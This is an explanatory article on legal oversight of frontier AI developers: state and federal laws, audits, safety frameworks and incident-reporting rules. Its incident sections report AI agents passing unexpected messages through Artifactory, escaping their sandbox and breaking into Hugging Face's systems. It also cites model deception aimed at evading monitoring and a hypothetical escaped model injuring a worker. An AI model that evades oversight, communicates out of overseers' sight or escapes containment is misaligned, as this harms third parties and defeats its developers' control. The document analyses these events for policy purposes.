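# External Oversight of AI Development for Legal Compliance

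## The laws, the overseers and the terms

External oversight of AI development means that regulators, attorneys general, auditors, independent evaluators and other outside bodies check how an AI company behaves. For years the companies that train the most capable models mostly made voluntary promises about safety. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since turned some of those promises into legal duties, and a bill in Congress would do the same for the whole United States. Under these laws a company must document how it handles the most severe risks of its models, follow what it wrote, and report serious incidents to the authorities.

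It is hard to tell from outside whether a developer is complying. Suppose a developer has promised in its published protocols to test every new model for help with biological weapons before its engineers use that model widely inside the company. The engineers start using a new model widely three weeks before the tests finish. Some months later, the developer publishes an accurate summary of the test results. Even thorough outside testing of the released model would not reveal the breach. To find it, somebody would have to compare the dates of the test runs with the access logs, and perhaps read the messages in which a worried employee asked whether this was all right. Those records are all on the company's own servers.

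### Duty, evidence, finding, consequence

Oversight of any kind needs four steps: a duty, evidence of what the company did, a finding on whether it met the duty, and a consequence. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315, 2026) includes all four. It requires large developers to comply with their own published protocols. An outside auditor gets access to the materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company published, and then reports on whether the company "substantially complied" and where it materially deviated. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' client alert *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

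Each step does little without the others. Late testing is only bad practice unless the law imposes a duty to test on time, and the Attorney General has no reason to inquire without evidence. Even with logs, someone has to determine whether a three-week delay was a material deviation or a scheduling slip. If that finding carries no consequence, it is only published.

Getting evidence is usually the hardest step, and there are three ways to get it from a company. The company can report on itself, which requires little of the state but lets the company choose the words. A truthful summary of the biological tests, for example, need not include the date they finished. An auditor can inspect the company, and will probably find the gap if someone thinks to compare the two sets of dates. Or an employee who was there can tell the authorities. The Illinois Act uses all three methods, which is sensible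 because they fail in different ways.

### Who the overseers are

American state laws often make an emergency agency the regulator. Illinois gave the job to its Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and incident reports in California go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York chose its financial regulator. These offices receive filings and reports, while the attorney general, a state's chief legal officer, brings the lawsuits.

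Private bodies do much of the inspection. Developers hire and pay auditors to check whether they followed the rules. An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses or designates to check AI developers or systems. Under the federal bill, it judges whether a company's precautions are good enough, which is a separate question from whether the company followed them. Independent evaluators mostly test models, usually by agreement with the developer, and a few now have continuing access to a developer's staff and systems.

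These bodies differ in what they know and what they can enforce. An attorney general can impose consequences through a court but starts with almost no evidence. An evaluator may know a great deal about a model but have no power to compel anyone to act. The UK AI Security Institute is in the evaluator's position, even though it is part of a government. It tests frontier models, some of them before release, but no statute gives it powers over developers, so it depends on their cooperation. China instead applies its check at launch, requiring providers of public generative AI services that could influence opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities.

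### Frontier models, catastrophic risk and frameworks

Nearly all the American duties depend on a few definitions, which the states copied from one another almost word for word.

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (individual additions or multiplications). That much computing would take 30,000 chips about 39 days if each sustained 10^15 operations a second. The count includes both the original training run and later training, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations becomes a frontier model if its developer then uses another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning (training by reward). The wording is less clear about a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model, and a small firm building on a very large open model would want a lawyer's opinion.

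Most of the heavier duties fall only on a *large frontier developer*, which the three state laws define as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue is an odd measure of danger, because a laboratory can raise billions from investors and train a model as capable as anyone's while selling nothing. The federal bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), partly addresses this by also counting spending. It defines a large developer as one that has had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. A laboratory that sells nothing would still not meet either definition, but a company with $60 million in revenue and $1.5 billion in spending over that period would be large under the bill and not under the state laws.

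*Catastrophic risk* is narrower than it sounds. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind. In the Illinois Act the model must

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
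- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight; or
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The statute excludes, among other things, risks from information already public in much the same form. The federal bill adds cyber weapons to the first item.

If a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and 60 people died over a year, each after a separate conversation, this would not count as a catastrophic risk under the statute, because there was no single incident and the conduct is not on the statute's list. A harder case is the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The list includes cyberattacks by agents without meaningful human oversight, and the definition depends on foreseeable harm rather than the harm that followed. People can disagree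 in good faith about whether anyone could have foreseen a billion dollars in damage, or more than 50 casualties, from agents behaving like that.

A *frontier AI framework* is a developer's own written protocols for assessing, managing and reducing these catastrophic risks, including which capabilities would count as dangerous, what the company will do if a model has them, and who decides on release. A legislature sets the topics the framework must cover, but the developer decides what to write about them and is then legally required to follow it. The same conduct can therefore be legal for one developer and illegal for another, because their frameworks differ.

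*Model evaluation* means testing what a model can do or tends to do. Evaluators might ask it for help with steps in making a pathogen and have biologists grade the answers, or put it in a simulated company network and see how far it breaks in. The results are evidence about the model. They can matter a great deal in judging the developer's conduct but can't replace that judgement, because a developer may have skipped the tests it promised even if its model turns out to be harmless, or may have an alarming model despite following every rule.

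### The laws as of December 2026

The table covers the enacted laws and the main federal bill. The thresholds and starting dates for the three state laws on developers come from a comparison by Latham & Watkins.

| Law or bill | Who it covers | Main dates | Responsible authority | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; most duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Applies from 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General | In force |
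| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | Applies from 1 January 2027 | Office within the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | Enacted, not yet in effect |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds as California | 1 January 2027 for disclosure statements; 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | Signed 6 July 2026 |
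| California SB 813 | IVOs that assess AI systems and models | Signed 9 September 2026 | State of California | Enacted |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Signed 9 September 2026 | State of California, through a registry | Enacted |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers of general-purpose models; extra duties where a model poses "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement powers from 2 August 2026; models already on the market by August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 | European Commission, through its AI Office | In force |
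| Federal FRONTIER Act | Large frontier developers; additional assessment for "very large" ones, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Regulations due 180 days after enactment; frameworks and first audits due after one year | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Introduced 23 July 2026; in House committee as of September |

The European threshold is a tenth of the American one. A model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train falls in the EU's stricter tier but meets none of the American definitions of a frontier model in the table. In November 2025, as part of its "digital omnibus", the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. The proposal did not change the starting dates for general-purpose models.

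### From "trust but verify" to mandatory audits

SB 53 grew out of an approach its supporters call "trust but verify", which first appeared in the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning. If legislators act before they have enough evidence, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Because companies have much of the technical knowledge, the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. This is partly meant to produce evidence for better laws later.

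There is a strong case for letting developers write their own protocols, since a statute that prescribed particular tests in 2025 would have looked dated by 2026. But the laws rely more on trust than on verification, because the company that wrote the protocols also supplies most of the evidence about whether they work. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a large developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess risks and precautions. Latham & Watkins calls this a "self-described policy commitment" as opposed to an audit mandate. A developer could presumably comply by writing that it uses outside assessors seldom and for narrow purposes.

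Illinois closed part of that gap by requiring a yearly audit by an independent third party. Its Act otherwise mirrors the California and New York laws, which the governors of those states signed in late 2025, as the Daily Herald reported. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit requirement as a significant step beyond the other two states. The requirement starts in 2028, so throughout 2027 verification under the state laws will depend on developers' reports, employees who come forward, and officials who ask good questions.

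California then turned to the supply of auditors and verifiers. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that SB 813 creates a framework for IVOs, and that AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The article refers to "new audit requirements", but the governor's office described a framework and a registry, neither of which requires developers to hire an auditor. Governor Gavin Newsom tied the signing to "recent incidents". Those incidents can't explain the audit mandate in Illinois, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July, before the Hugging Face attack had become a political issue.

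Few people know this field. One contributor to the Carnegie report has since joined Anthropic, another now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of the report's advisers has gone to OpenAI.

Federal verification is still voluntary. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. The FRONTIER Act would go much further than any state has. It would require a yearly compliance audit of every large developer, and a licensed IVO would separately assess whether the very large ones take adequate precautions. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the sponsors took the bill from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act.

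The bill has backers in both parties but has hardly moved. In early September, the legislative tracker page *FRONTIER Act* (LegiScan, 2026) listed no action beyond the bill's referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to add language on keeping models contained and vote on the bill that month. On 16 September, the two lead sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, were among ten members who wrote to House leaders to press for action on AI bills. The press release, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (U.S. Representative Lori Trahan, 2026), linked the letter to the Hugging Face attack. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that separate Senate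 talks on a bipartisan safety bill had stalled by the end of the month. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

If Congress acts, Illinois's agency can designate a federal law as a substitute for the state's rules. A developer that declares it will follow the federal law, and does so, then counts as complying in Illinois. The federal law must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's, so a statute that required only published frameworks and incident reports would not qualify.

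## What it means for a developer to comply

An audit report that finds a developer in compliance answers a narrower question than many of its readers will assume. People tend to run together four questions about an AI company:

- Did the developer obey the statute?
- Did it follow its own framework?
- Is the framework good enough, so that a company that follows it keeps catastrophic risk acceptably low?
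- Is the model safe?

Someone with the right documents can usually settle whether a company obeyed the statute or followed its framework. An outside check of this is called a *compliance audit*. An *adequacy assessment* is an outside judgement of whether the framework is good enough. It always contains an opinion, because the answer depends partly on how much risk people should tolerate. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) makes the same distinction and deals only with compliance. No document can show that the model itself is safe. Evaluators can collect evidence, but a model that passed every test may still do harm after release.

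### How a promise becomes a legal duty

A company that broke its safety framework used to be breaking only a voluntary commitment. In July 2025, before any American state law on frontier developers was in force, xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the usual published account of a model's tests and limits. xAI had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives this as an example of a company not following through.

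The Illinois General Assembly gave such commitments legal force by requiring large developers, from 2028, to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers ten listed topics. A company therefore can't comply by promising nothing, or by writing a framework and not implementing it. Failing to follow one's own framework is itself a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. A developer can also follow its framework to the letter and still break the law, for example by skipping the audit. California's SB 53 also carries fines of up to $1 million for breaking one's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

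Illinois also bans large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. If the developer that finished its biological tests three weeks late and later published accurate results claims that it followed its framework throughout, it has made a false statement as well as broken its promise. The ban covers interviews as well as formal reports, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The equivalent rule in the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives is narrower. It applies only to the transparency reports that accompany new models, and only to inaccuracies the developer knows about.

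Illinois bars both large and smaller frontier developers from misleading people about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause applies only to large ones.

The weak point is that developers can rewrite their own frameworks. After a material change, a developer in Illinois has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, but there is no test of whether the justification is good and no rule on which version binds the company in the meantime. Stelling and colleagues found several revisions that loosened a framework. Google DeepMind had used a doubling of 2020–2024 rates to illustrate its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but later removed the number. xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, published the month after Grok 4's release, omitted the thresholds. There may have been good reasons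 for these changes, but the companies gave no clear justification. In February 2026, Anthropic did explain at length why it was removing its commitment to pause development unilaterally.

### What the Illinois audit covers

The yearly audit required in Illinois covers only part of the Act. Section 10 of the enacted text, Public Act 104-0538, requires an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section". The audit therefore covers the framework and its yearly review, the transparency reports, the regular summaries of risks from internal use, the rules on redaction and the ban on false statements. It does not cover the duty to report critical safety incidents (Section 15), the disclosure statements (Section 18) or the whistleblower protections (Section 20).

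Suppose a developer loses control of a model, someone is injured as a result, and the developer takes two weeks to notify the state when the law allows 72 hours. The Attorney General could sue over the delay, but the audit does not include checking for it. The auditor might still come across it. Every framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to such incidents, and if this developer committed in its framework to notifying the state on time, the late notice also breaches the framework.

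Some of the drafters may have intended a wider audit. The Illinois Act's provision that lets a federal law substitute for the state's refers to audits of incident reporting as though Illinois required them. A court might give that some weight, but the clause that creates the audit is clear enough.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls, meaning its own procedures and checks for meeting its duties. The Act does not define "substantially", so if tests ran three weeks late, an auditor could reasonably decide either way on whether the delay was material. It looks material if hundreds of engineers were using a far more capable model during those weeks, but perhaps not if the model was barely stronger than one the company had already tested.

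The penalty clause makes no such allowance. It applies to any large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and the severity of the failure affects only the amount of the penalty. A company could in principle receive a favourable audit report and still be sued over the same three weeks, though an attorney general with a small staff would probably not pursue such a case.

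### Checking a vague promise

An auditor can't check compliance with a sentence that commits the company to nothing. In one version of its policy, Anthropic wrote that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions on a model's capabilities and safeguards, so it would have complied whether or not it sought any. Other commitments depend on what rivals do. Anthropic also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer had reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. An auditor checking that decision would have to assess the other developer's model too.

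Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing optional language with if-then commitments, which specify the conditions that trigger an action. They wrote about voluntary reviews, but their three ways of assessing compliance would work just as well in a legal audit.

The easiest way to assess a developer's compliance is to grade each commitment as written, with a pass, a fail or something in between. The results are simple to read, but they depend heavily on how the reviewer interprets vague wording.

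A reviewer can instead work from controls, which are specific, observable measures. For example, a company may have promised that its safety case, a structured argument that a model's risk is acceptable, will stay accurate after release. Accuracy is hard to check directly, but it is much easier to check whether two employees are assigned to monitor the safety case, whether someone reviews the possible threats every quarter, and whether the team meets after each release. The reviewer tests a random set of such controls and notes the deviations. Homewood and colleagues don't dwell on the danger that a company could pass every one of these checks while its safety case was badly out of date.

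The remaining method grades the maturity of a process on a five-level scale, often with the middle level as the target. A company that promised to forecast when its models will reach dangerous capabilities would be at the bottom level if it made hardly any forecasts, and at the middle level if it forecast consistently and its managers used the results in their decisions. This method suits complicated processes, but it is expensive to set up and few people use it for compliance.

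Any kind of review can change behaviour before the reviewer finds anything. Homewood and colleagues cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and that some tell outside reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management. Others keep quiet because they fear retaliation or because a written admission could later help prove in court that the company was negligent.

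### What companies had promised

How much an auditor can check depends on what companies wrote in their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Possible scores on each criterion ranged from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard, with lower marks for "may" than for "will". The overall score is a weighted average in which four areas count equally. One researcher first scored three of these areas and another scored the fourth, risk governance, then two more reviewed all the scores.

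Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, but a company that copied the best of the twelve companies' provisions on each criterion would have scored 54%.

The twelve companies' commitments to external audits varied widely. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for committing to annual external audits of compliance with its framework. Anthropic scored 75%, Amazon and OpenAI 50%, Cohere 25%, six companies 10%, and NVIDIA zero. Scores for internal audits were lower. Microsoft scored 50%, Anthropic and G42 25%, Google DeepMind and xAI 10%, and the other seven zero. None of the twelve committed not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

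Anthropic committed to outside reviews about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Even a good score would therefore show that Anthropic followed its framework, but not that the framework worked.

The main limitation of these scores is that they measure whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company could score well on thresholds while setting them too high to catch a dangerous model. The researchers also disclose that they worked at SaferAI, which helped G42 write its framework, and Anthropic has since replaced the policy they scored.

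### The federal bill's two tiers

The FRONTIER Act would have an IVO judge whether a framework is adequate, but only for very large developers. Its compliance audit for large developers covers only the framework, whereas the Illinois audit also covers transparency reports and the truthfulness of statements. Very large developers would undergo the adequacy assessment in addition to the audit, and the IVO would report at least every six months. It would assess the framework, the company's governance, its monitoring of risks and its response to the risks it detects.

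A company with $3 billion in revenue and $9 billion in AI spending over three years would fall below the upper tier, so no IVO would have to look at its framework. The framework would still have to meet the minimum requirements that the Under Secretary of Commerce must set for all frameworks, which might rule out the worst thresholds. The Illinois Act lists topics but sets no comparable minimum.

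The IVO's yardstick is whether the company has reduced risk enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and magnitude of both. The bill has no formula, but the natural reading is that a model passes if

B > p × L

where B is the expected benefit, p is the probability of a catastrophe and L is the loss if it happens.

Suppose a model brings $20 billion in benefits a year, and the catastrophe in question would kill 100,000 people. If the assessor values each life at $10 million, the loss is $1 trillion, and the model passes as long as the yearly probability of the catastrophe is below 2%. It would pass at 1% and fail at 3%, but nobody can reliably tell those probabilities apart for an event that has never happened, so the verdict would depend on the assessor's guess.

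Even with better estimates, if a rival already sells a model that is nearly as good, it is unclear whether the assessor should count the full $20 billion or only the small improvement. The standard also permits more danger as a model becomes more useful, and it doesn't require cheap precautions once the model has passed. At a 1% probability, the expected loss is $10 billion a year. A $5 million safeguard that halved the probability would reduce that loss by $5 billion, but the company could leave it out and still meet the standard.

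In the bill's defence, courts routinely apply vague standards such as "reasonable care", and a fixed numerical limit would need the same measurements that nobody has. Applicants for an IVO licence would have to submit their metrics and methods for approval, so the approved plans might define what the standard means in practice. Applicants would get little help from the companies, since all twelve in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored 0% on stating, in numbers, how severe and how probable a harm they would accept.

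Failing the standard would not in itself lead to a fine. The penalties in the IVO section are for procedural failures, such as not hiring an IVO, refusing it access or not responding to its report. A developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about the recommended corrections. Under the bill's wording, it could apparently answer that it will do very little and still avoid a fine. But if the risk were imminent, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the model.

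### A weak threshold, faithfully kept

A hypothetical developer promises to add safeguards against biological misuse once a model helps untrained volunteers complete 90% of the steps in a laboratory exercise. It tests its new model on schedule, and the volunteers complete 70%. The company publishes the result accurately and releases the model without the safeguards, although most outside biologists think they should start at 50%.

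A rival has chosen that 50% threshold. Its model helps volunteers complete 55% of the steps, but the company releases it without the safeguards. Both companies are large developers under the Illinois Act, and the Act's framework duties have taken effect.

| Question | 90% threshold, model at 70% | 50% threshold, model at 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Did it obey the statute? | Yes, if its other filings are in order | No |
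| Did it follow its framework? | Yes | No |
| Is the framework good enough? | Probably not | Probably, on this point |
| Is the model safe? | Unknown, and the result is worrying | Unknown, and somewhat less worrying |

Because each company writes its own rules, the rival owes a penalty even though it has the better framework and the less worrying model. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to recommend high thresholds. Under the federal bill, an IVO could call the 90% threshold a deficiency, but only if the company was very large. By contrast, companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must supply frameworks that meet specified criteria, so a poor enough framework can itself be a compliance failure.

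A single careless remark could put the first developer in breach of the statute. Suppose its own scientists have warned that 90% is far too high, and its chief executive then tells a reporter that the framework makes a biological catastrophe practically impossible. The statute forbids materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, and this may well be one.

The model might still turn out to be harmless, perhaps because the exercise left out the hardest step or because nobody with bad intentions ever tries to misuse it. But that would be luck, and 90% would still not be a sensible threshold.

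### Auditing standards that barely exist

Auditors would have to follow standards that hardly exist yet. The Illinois General Assembly requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and the federal bill has a similar phrase. Financial auditing has a published body of such standards, which accountants have refined over decades, but frontier AI has no equivalent. In May 2025, Homewood and colleagues found no practical guidance on how to review a company's compliance with its framework. The specialist evaluation firms, which knew frontier models best, had no experience with such reviews.

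A critic can fairly object that each auditor will have to set its own standard, so two competent auditors could disagree about the same company, and the company can't know in advance what it must do to pass. The federal bill orders the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for IVO assessments but not for compliance audits.

One reply is that standards grow out of practice, so some audits have to come before the standards do. Illinois helps a little by requiring each audit report to describe its methods and the developer to publish a redacted copy, so auditors will be able to copy and criticise one another. They can also borrow methods from existing kinds of assessment. Financial auditors already test controls under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, the 2002 American law on corporate accounts, and Anthropic holds an outside certification for information security.

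In Stelling and colleagues' scoring, a company with the best provision on every criterion would have reached 75% on risk governance, which includes decision-making, audit and board oversight, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. They suggest that governance can draw on long experience in banking, aviation and nuclear power, while risk analysis for frontier AI may need methods that don't exist yet. If they are right, the objection has limited force against compliance audits, since comparing test dates with access logs is ordinary audit work, but it is a serious problem for adequacy assessments, where the IVO needs a defensible estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

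Learning by practice is also risky because the first auditors may be inexperienced or lenient. If enough of their reports look alike, other auditors will treat that level of scrutiny as generally accepted. The few firms that conduct the first Illinois audits in 2028 will have much influence over what "generally accepted" comes to mean.

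## What developers must report, to whom and how soon

Until the first Illinois audits in 2028, most of what state officials know about a developer will come from the developer's own reports. American laws require four kinds: a public transparency report on each new model, a confidential summary of the risks from models the developer uses internally, a report on each serious incident, and a registration statement that names the developer and its owners.

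### Four kinds of report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every frontier developer to publish a *transparency report* before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report can be short, with the release date, the supported languages and types of output, the intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, say how far outside evaluators were involved, and describe the other steps it took under its framework. It can include all this in its model card. New York requires an identical report, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and Illinois adds a requirement that the summaries be machine-readable.

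European regulators get more information, and get it earlier. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must send the AI Office a detailed Model Report before they place a model on the market (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025). The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

In the American states, a developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report on a model until it makes the model available to a third party, and lending it to an outside evaluator doesn't count. The *internal-use summary* partly fills this gap. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send officials a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from its own use of its models. In California the developer picks the schedule and informs the Office of Emergency Services, whereas in New York the regulator must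 agree to it. In California, only officials with a specific need to know may read the summaries. A California Legislature analysis lists the removal of internal-use assessments from public disclosure among the late changes to the bill.

The phrase "any assessment" is loose, because a developer that assessed nothing for a quarter would seem to have nothing to send. But its framework must describe how it assesses internal risks, so going without assessments for long would probably breach that framework.

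Developers send short *incident reports* to officials. They use the states' reporting forms to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and to indicate whether it involved internal use of a model.

New York and Illinois also require a *registration statement*, which both laws call a disclosure statement. Without a current one, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the statement to list the company's names and addresses, three contacts for official inquiries, and its owners. A privately held company must list everyone who holds at least 5% or has done so in the past five years. Developers renew the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. Their fees pay for the oversight.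 Illinois publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

California has no register of the developers its law covers, which makes them harder to identify. An agency can't notice that a report is missing if it doesn't know that the company must file one. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted two publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026, xAI and OpenAI, and only OpenAI as a large one.

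### Deadlines and clocks

| Law or bill | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Discovering the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it | 72 hours | Office within the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | Learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred | 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
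| Federal FRONTIER Act (bill) | Same as Illinois | 72 hours | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; state attorneys general who opt in |
| EU code of practice | Becoming aware that the model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

All four American texts also require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering that a critical safety incident puts people in immediate danger of being killed or badly hurt.

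The European deadlines come from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). A signatory has

- two days if its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model);
- ten days for a death; and
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

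A hack has a shorter reporting deadline than a death, presumably because it takes longer to work out whether a model contributed to someone's death. These deadlines bind only companies that sign the code. The AI Act itself requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) treats the Act's reporting rules for high-risk systems as a separate matter.

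The event that starts a reporting period can matter as much as the period's length. Suppose a model escapes from a test on 1 March and interferes with a factory's machines, and a worker breaks an arm. On 3 March an engineer at the developer finds logs that point clearly to the model, and an internal review confirms it on 13 March. In New York and Illinois the report is due on 6 March, because the logs were enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. A signatory of the European code would have until 8 March, because the incident was a cyberattack. In California the deadline is 18 March if finding the logs counts as "discovering" the incident. A company could argue that it discovered the incident only when the review ended, which would give it until 28 March.

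State rules require very little of American developers after the first report. Developers may amend it if they learn more, but they don't have to, so a brief, accurate report sent within 72 hours would satisfy the rules without any follow-up. Signatories of the European code must send updates on an unresolved incident at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must analyze the root cause, including the inputs used and any safeguards that failed. The Commission has also published a template for these reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

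### What counts as an incident

None of these deadlines matters if the event falls outside the definition. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in nearly the same words, as any of the following:

1. unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
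3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury; or
4. a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The fourth item doesn't apply when the deception occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. For example, a developer may have to report that a model falsified its logs during ordinary programming work, but not that it did so in a test built to see whether it would.

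If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, none of the three states would require a report, because nobody would have been hurt. The 24-hour rule wouldn't apply either, because it covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. Cutting California's deadline from 15 days to one hour wouldn't help, because the duty to report would arise only after somebody had used the stolen model to injure people, when a warning would be of limited use.

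The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives drops the injury condition from the first and third items. A developer would have to report the theft within 72 hours, whether or not it caused harm. The deadline would be five days under the European code.

New York once had a broader definition too. As first enacted, the RAISE Act covered "safety incidents". JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* says these included autonomous model behaviour, unauthorised access to weights and control failures, if they caused critical harm or increased the risk of it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, which brought some key definitions into line with California's, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. The 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief trigger improve on California's law, as the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI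 Safety Bill Signed Into Law* had said, but they now apply to a much shorter list of events.

### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had begun passing messages to one another in May through Artifactory, a system for storing software packages. OpenAI had not expected this. In early July the agents compromised Artifactory and caused an outage. They then used a separate, previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to escape their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and break into Hugging Face's systems.

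The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 agent actions (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, 2026). The agents had reached five customer datasets, internal credentials, a database and some source-code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any software it shipped. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype.

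Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous agent system (Cyber Daily, *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident*, 2026). OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents were its own (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). The independent evaluator METR later investigated the agents' behaviour.

| Rule | Does the break-in count? | In force in July 2026? |
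|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Probably not, though the deception clause is arguable | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act, final text | Same as California | No |
| New York RAISE Act, original text | Very likely, as a control failure | No, replaced in March |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | No, signed two days before the main attack |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Yes, as a loss of control | No, introduced on 23 July |
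| EU code of practice | Probably, as a cyberattack | Yes, but the Commission could not yet enforce it |

California's was the only state law in force. The first and third items of its definition are not met because nobody died or suffered bodily injury. The second is less clear, because an unsupervised cyberattack is on the list of conduct that can amount to a catastrophic risk. But the most natural reading of such a risk having "materialised" is that damage on that scale occurred, and there is no sign of a billion dollars in losses.

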